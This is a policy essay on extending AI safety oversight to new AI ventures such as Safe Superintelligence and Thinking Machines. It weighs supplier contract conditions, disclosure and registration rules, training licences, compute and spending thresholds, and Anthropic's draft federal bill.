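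In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models through 2032. OpenAI wrote that these rights include models developed after it reaches artificial general intelligence, "with appropriate safety guardrails." That phrase doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate or what happens if the companies disagree. By April 2026 the licence was no longer exclusive, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). OpenAI may therefore license the same models to other companies, and it would have to negotiate guardrails with each one.

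### What Nvidia asked of Safe Superintelligence

Nvidia's deal with Safe Superintelligence was a good opportunity to set a safety condition, because the startup was getting both money and chips from the same company. Nvidia had already seen some of the startup's closely guarded research when the companies announced the deal on July 27, 2026. It reportedly invested $5 billion and promised access to Vera Rubin, its newest generation of AI systems. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the startup expects to have ten times as much computing power within twelve months.

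Nvidia's announcement describes the research as a route to "robustly aligned" AI, but it mentions no safety test, limit on training, duty to report or right to stop the work. It mentions that the two companies will work together on Nvidia's hardware. The private contract may contain safety terms. Investors often negotiate board seats and vetoes, or pay in instalments, and Nvidia could have made later payments depend on test results.

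A chip maker such as Nvidia has the most leverage before it delivers its chips. Once a startup owns them, Nvidia can refuse to send more but can't easily take any back. A cloud company can quickly cut off a customer that rents its computing power. The announcement doesn't make clear whether Safe Superintelligence will own its new systems or rent them.

Nvidia has also invested in Thinking Machines, in a partnership that Nvidia says will deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. A gigawatt could power and cool roughly 700,000 of the older H100 chips, which could together perform 10^26 operations in about four days. The newer chips should be faster. An investor who gets a safety report every three months could therefore learn of a training run long after it finished.

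Even if Nvidia looked carefully at Safe Superintelligence's research, the public has no way to find out what it saw. Nvidia's directors answer to its shareholders, who gain when startups buy more chips. If the directors had noticed a serious danger and invested anyway, they wouldn't have had to explain that decision to a regulator. In Bovens's terms, Safe Superintelligence may be accountable to Nvidia, but that doesn't give anyone else the right to question either company.

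### Proposals for investors, cloud companies and government buyers

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers make supervision "a condition of money, cover, and compute." The supervisors would work inside an AI company with the same access as employees. A common fund would pay them, and they could block a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a stated size.

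As a first step, Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI company to answer three questions publicly: who inside the company can stop the work, who outside it checks its decisions, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer would give a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop procedure that the company has used or tested. A company that had never tested one could say so.

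Different buyers and investors could use these questions in different ways:

- Pension funds and asset managers could publish which companies have answered and vote their shares accordingly.
- Government buyers could refuse to sign a contract without answers, and legislatures could attach the questions to defence budgets.
- Hospitals, banks and other large customers could ask before they buy.

Safe Superintelligence sells nothing and its shares aren't publicly traded, so it has no customers or public shareholders who could influence it directly. But Nvidia and Alphabet have both invested in it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). A pension fund that owns shares in either investor could ask what safety terms that investor got.

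Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company facing a stop to years of work could withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work to another country. They expect contracts to bind only willing companies and want legislation to follow. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if companies adopted the proposal.

The best precedent for these safety conditions is the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks before the United States had a central bank. It published its findings and expelled banks that failed its examinations. Expulsion was a serious threat because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with one another. AI companies have no such shared institution, and a startup that one cloud company turns away can try another.

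There is little sign that anyone has applied these proposals to new ventures. Use policies are common but mostly govern what customers do with a model, rather than how a startup trains one. Government buyers have sometimes wanted fewer conditions. The Pentagon's contract with Google, which led Alex Turner to resign, allows any lawful use.

### Whether suppliers would enforce a condition

The obvious objection is that suppliers make money when their customers grow. SpaceX now earns more than half its revenue by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Such a company will be reluctant to cut off a customer over a failed test.

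But a shortage of chips makes enforcement cheaper. Cape Fear Advisors reported that SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers." If so, SpaceX could enforce a safety condition without losing much revenue.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could use the same power to cancel the contract during a shortage and charge two or three times as much, according to *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would lose revenue if computing power became cheap. Suppliers with this much leverage will probably use it to raise prices before they use it to ask for safety tests.

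Startups can also switch suppliers. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* that Reflection AI, a startup founded by former DeepMind researchers, is paying SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power through 2029. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy about 75 million chip-hours a month, enough to pass 10^26 operations in about a month if Reflection used them all for one training run. If SpaceX demanded safety tests, Reflection could use its own exit clause and look for a cloud company that didn't, which would be hard during a chip shortage but easy once chips were plentiful.

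A condition would be harder to escape if it came from Nvidia, which has invested in Reflection and makes the chips that SpaceX rents out. Cloud companies could instead agree on a common clause, but competitors who jointly refuse to serve a customer risk an antitrust case. A law requiring the same clause in every large cloud contract would avoid that risk and leave startups fewer places to rent computing power without it.

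Safety conditions could also protect large companies from new competitors. If a round of tests cost $1 million, it would add less than 1% to the cost of a $140 million training run but 10% to the cost of a $10 million one. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest matching the rules to a model's capability and letting small developers share supervisors, though they accept that this would only narrow the gap. A high trigger, such as the 35 million chip-hours in the example, would exempt most startups.

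Suppliers that compete with their customers are a more serious problem. Google is Discovery Loop's cloud partner and also develops its own AI, while SpaceX trains models that compete with Anthropic's. Either could use a safety clause to delay a rival, or learn from the rival's test results how good its next model will be. So the tester in the example tells the cloud company only whether the model passed, and an arbitrator settles disputes. The cloud company should also put its own models through the same tests, so that a startup could challenge any limit its supplier doesn't meet.

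## Designing disclosure rules that reach new ventures

A safety condition in a contract binds only the companies that signed it, and outsiders may never learn that it exists. A law can also cover a venture whose suppliers and investors set no such conditions. Lawmakers have to decide what a new company must tell the government, and how early.

Most of the options would give officials information without letting them stop anything. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay about an early federal draft, calls such a law a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill, and argues that visibility is clearly better than none. But visibility alone falls short of accountability as Bovens defines it, so any of these rules would need to let the regulator ask follow-up questions and fine a company that doesn't answer. Otherwise, founders could comply by filing a nearly empty form.

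### Notice before a large training run

Under a notice rule, a company tells a regulator before it starts a training run above a set size. A two-page notice would be enough to list the planned number of operations, the start date, the location of the chips, the person who can stop the run, and the tests the company will do during it.

The United States briefly had a similar requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report ongoing or planned training runs above 10^26 operations, and the Commerce Department later proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule.

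A notice would probably take a small company a few days to prepare, since anyone renting tens of thousands of chips already has a plan for them. Founders would worry more about leaks, because competitors would want to see their training plans. The regulator would have to keep notices confidential, so the public would learn little from them.

A company can most easily avoid the rule by planning a training run just below the compute threshold. If Thinking Machines had trained Inkling on 40 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion, the first stage would have taken about 9.8 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. A company could also plan a small run and extend it if it went well, so the rule should require notice from anyone who can't rule out crossing the threshold.

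Founders could also choose not to file and go unnoticed. Requiring cloud companies to report their largest customers would make this harder, because a regulator could compare those reports with developers' filings. This check wouldn't cover startups that own their chips. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place them only on developers.

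### Registration, and rules for the company as a whole

A registration rule would apply once a company had spent a set sum, say $100 million, on AI development in twelve months. Within 30 days, the company would have to tell the regulator who controls it, who is responsible for safety, where it gets its computing power and whether it is training a large model. It would update the entry every year. Similarly, American investment advisers generally have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission once they manage more than $110 million.

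Registration is a light form of company-based regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for the full version, in which a developer's duties depend on facts about the organisation, such as its yearly spending on AI research or computing power. The rules would focus on the company's procedures and activities. Rules about particular models or uses would still exist but would matter less.

This approach suits research ventures, which may not have one finished model for a regulator to examine. A startup might train dozens of experimental versions, distil one into another, and let the best ones keep learning after release, as Sutskever expects Safe Superintelligence's models to do. A duty to protect weights or give staff a way to report danger can cover all of that work without anyone having to decide what counts as a separate model.

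The work involved depends on what the law requires. Registering would take a few hours, but a safety framework, a security programme and regular risk reports might take three full-time people. That is 7% of Discovery Loop's staff of 43 and a negligible share of Google's. A legislator might therefore set a low threshold for registration and a much higher one for the other requirements.

A startup could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its costs among related companies, or by getting chips from an investor in exchange for shares. The law could add affiliates' spending together and count donated or discounted computing at its market price. The threshold would still cover some harmless companies, such as one that spends heavily on AI for drug discovery, but they would only have to fill in a form.

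### Duties that start with internal use

Several new ventures plan to use their best models for their own research long before they sell anything. In a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asks for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". FAR.AI, which tested Inkling, signed the letter.

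Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals from June, would require large developers to publish a risk report every six months, covering the models they offer to outsiders and "any substantially riskier models the developer deploys internally". Six months is a long time if a company uses a model to build its successor. A stricter rule would require the company to test a large model and send the results to the regulator before its staff use the model for real work.

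This rule would cost a small company more than any other rule that only provides information, because it requires real testing. Repeating the tests for every weekly version would be excessive. METR's draft policy for smaller developers requires repeat tests only at set intervals or after a large increase in computing power.

Companies would probably try to avoid disclosure rules by calling everything research. If developers have an AI agent run a thousand experiments to test how well it runs them, they can plausibly say that they are still evaluating it. A law could avoid that argument by requiring disclosure after events recorded in a company's own logs, such as when a model's changes go into the code that trains its successor, or when it works for more than a day without a person approving anything.

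Legislators should settle the definitions in disclosure rules early. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report four years after Congress passed it.

### Duties that follow a model to its new owner

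When a company sells or licenses a powerful model, the law could make the recipient responsible for its own copy. The seller would hand over its test results and a list of known problems, and tell the regulator who now has the weights. New York dropped a narrower clause of this kind from the RAISE Act.

A small buyer could then take on duties written for a company a hundred times its size. A fairer rule would give every recipient a few basic duties, such as keeping the safeguards working, protecting the weights and reporting incidents, and apply the full set only to large companies.

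This rule would help most with controlled spin-outs and licence-and-hire deals, where weights or code are transferred. Founders who simply resign usually take only know-how, so there is no transfer to report. A buyer could avoid the rule by hiring the team and rebuilding the model, or by training a new model on the old one's output. The rule is also hard to apply to open-weight models, because the developer doesn't know who has downloaded them. The duty would have to fall on companies that heavily modify such a model, much as it does under the EU's current guidelines.

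### A licence to train

Under a licensing system, a company would need the government's approval before starting a large training run. Sam Altman suggested creating an agency with that power when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. Licensing would let officials block a run as well as learn about it, but it would be by far the most expensive option for a startup.

If a startup rented 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each and they sat idle for the 90 days the agency took to decide, the wait would cost $2.4 million a day, or $216 million in total. That is more than the roughly $140 million that a run of 10^26 operations costs. Sensible founders would apply before renting the chips, or use them for smaller runs in the meantime, but they would still lose three months to competitors.

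Much would depend on what happens when the agency misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal to require an evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, before each release. It concluded that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", because CAISI could not block a release and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. A licensing agency would have the same problem. If a missed deadline counted as approval, an understaffed agency would approve applications it had not reviewed, while counting it as refusal would stop developers from training their models.

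A startup could avoid the licence by training in another country or staying below the licensing threshold. Officials could also misuse the power against a company they disliked. Anthropic's framework suggests protections against this, including requiring the agency to go to court to stop a model and letting it act only on listed violations.

### What each option would have revealed

The table shows how the options would apply to Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, and Character.AI at its founding. The assumed thresholds are 10^25 operations for the compute rule, $100 million in annual spending for registration, and $1 billion for full company-based duties. The spending dates are guesses based on how much the companies had raised.

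| Option | Character.AI, November 2021 | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before training | Nothing | Before its first run above the line, if it has had one | Before it trained Inkling | Regulator |
| Registration by spending | Nothing at founding | Probably in 2025 | Probably by early 2026 | Regulator, and the public if the register is open |
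| Duties on internal use | Nothing | When staff first put a large model to work | Before July 2026, if staff used Inkling before its release | Regulator |
| Duties on transferred models | Nothing at founding; August 2024 at the earliest | Nothing so far | After July 2026, about companies that heavily modify Inkling | Regulator and recipient |
| Full company-based duties | Nothing | Probably after Nvidia's investment in July 2026 | Probably once its large Nvidia systems are running | Regulator and public |
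| Licence to train | Nothing | Before its first run above the line | Before it trained Inkling | Regulator |

None of the options would have revealed anything about Character.AI when Shazeer and De Freitas founded it. It had no model, and it probably couldn't have afforded to train one above the threshold of 10^25 operations. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which works out to about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the threshold. A threshold based on users would also have missed Character.AI, because a company has no users before it launches. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball, for example, applies at an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States.

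Character.AI's danger came from what it sold and to whom, so a rule about the product would have suited it better. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators of any size to publish a protocol for dealing with users who mention suicide. Had the law been in force when Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, the company would have needed that protocol at launch.

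A regulator might also have wanted to know that Google had reportedly refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot. A law could require large labs to tell regulators confidentially when they block a release on safety grounds, so that officials would recognise the project if it reappeared elsewhere. But labs might then attribute every refusal to commercial reasons to avoid reporting it.

For Safe Superintelligence, requiring companies to register based on their spending is the most dependable option. The company hasn't disclosed its computing power, so a regulator couldn't tell whether it had failed to file a notice or had nothing to report. A $2 billion funding round is hard to hide, and an official who read about the company's round in April 2025 could have written to ask why it wasn't on the register.

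What the disclosure rules would have revealed about Thinking Machines depends almost entirely on the compute threshold. At 10^26, the threshold in the American laws, the notice, internal-use and licence rules would have produced no information about its model Inkling. At 10^25, the regulator would have known about Inkling well before its release, with time to ask for the weapons and hacking scores that Thinking Machines left out of its model card. Once the company had published the weights, it would have been too late to act on even a very bad score.

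A combination of rules would work better than any single one. Requiring companies to register once their spending passes a low threshold would put little burden on them, and officials would know which ones to watch. Through duties on internal use, officials would also learn about the models that matter most. I would put notice third, since a registered company could give it in the same form. Licensing makes sense only if the government first builds an agency that can decide on applications on time.

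### Anthropic's draft bill and the 10^25 line

In October 2026, a public argument began over which AI developers safety rules should cover. Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft federal bill, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), and Politico published the draft on October 16. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote on X that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems.

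Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported that the leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks argued that smaller companies would struggle more with the costs, which would favour rich laboratories like Anthropic.

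Sacks has a point about compute alone. At the same rough prices as before, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many startups can afford. But Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that cross 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Very few startups have total spending of $1 billion a year.

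It is crucial to know whether the October draft kept that second test, but the coverage of Sacks's objection gives only the compute figure. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The draft therefore probably has some test of money, but Cimino was summarizing its intent, not quoting its text. Until someone checks the definitions in the draft itself, the compute figure of 10^25 is only reported, and the tiers are inferred from the framework.

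Safety advocates criticised the draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because outside evaluators could certify themselves without a licence. A startup might like that, since evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. Hashim did find the provisions on automated AI research and on models that escape containment useful, and both matter for companies like Discovery Loop.

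The clause on state laws may matter most for new ventures. According to Hashim, the draft would override SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 where they govern frontier AI. If it also kept the framework's financial test, a company training above 10^26 operations with no revenue and $900 million of yearly spending would fall outside the federal law and would no longer have to report incidents to California. That company could have fewer duties than it has now, even though the bill's critics say it reaches too many startups.

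Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised changes to the bill. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. A simple fix for the gap would be to let state law still apply to any developer that the federal law leaves out.

### Whether to exempt small companies

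The usual case for an exemption has two parts. The first is that startups and smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models" and should not carry unnecessary burdens, which is why Anthropic approved of exempting them when it endorsed SB 53. The second is Sacks's argument about competition. California's legislature raised the bill's revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, partly in response to opponents' concerns.

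Both arguments are right about most startups, but they assume that a company with little revenue is small. Revenue reflects how many customers a company has. Whether its model could be dangerous has more to do with how much money and compute it puts into building the model. An AI company can put a lot into a model while earning little, and Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example.

A revenue threshold can exempt a company from the law altogether. The early federal draft applied one even to ordinary "frontier developers", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company with no sales would have had no duties as a frontier developer, however large its model. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no revenue test for ordinary frontier developers.

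Anthropic has usually proposed a spending threshold alongside a revenue threshold. In July 2025 it suggested covering companies with annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. By June 2026 it had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and added a compute threshold, but kept the $1 billion threshold for research spending. Under either version, Safe Superintelligence could qualify without any revenue.

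Compute and spending thresholds also have weaknesses. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029, and a fixed threshold will miss it. Anthropic accepts that this may happen and suggests eventually moving to a threshold based on capabilities, with a government agency reviewing the criteria at least once a year. A capability test would be closest to what the public cares about, but a company would have to run the tests before anyone knew whether the rules applied to it. A simple compute or spending threshold would therefore still be needed to decide which companies must run them.

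To address both sides' concerns, a legislator could exempt small companies from most compliance work but still require nearly all of the reporting. A startup that has spent $100 million can afford to fill in a form, and officials would learn from the form when the company was close to having a model that could do serious harm. It shouldn't need a compliance department until it has such a model.

### Voluntary alternatives

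Companies can act before Congress does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation based on five principles, including embedded evaluators with employee-level access and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators. Amodei hopes that rivals will copy good practices, partly because job candidates ask for them. He says that when recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, it almost always has an effect.

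That pressure could work on new ventures, which need the same scarce researchers. It would be weakest at a company whose recruits came for the freedom to build quickly. Coalition members who signed the ARI letter said voluntary commitments in general "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a standards body for the industry, but its entry rules could exclude new ventures. When the Frontier Model Forum began in 2023, it was open to companies that developed and deployed frontier models. A similar rule would exclude Safe Superintelligence, which has released nothing, and perhaps Thinking Machines, whose model is behind the frontier. To reach new ventures, the body would have to admit companies that are still training their first model and set fees according to company size.

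A venture might join to reassure customers and investors, or to get safety tests it couldn't afford to develop. Thinking Machines already pays for outside testing and writes about it, so it would have little to lose. Safe Superintelligence has no customers to reassure and keeps its research secret, so it would need another reason to join. Any founder might also hesitate to show test results to a body run by three competitors.

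A venture would be bound only by its contract with the standards body, and could resign if it disliked a ruling. In contrast, most American brokerage firms that deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, an industry body that can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most of FINRA's rules. Congress could give an AI standards body the same kind of backing, but unless a public regulator approved the rules, Congress would be letting three large labs decide what their former employees' companies must do.
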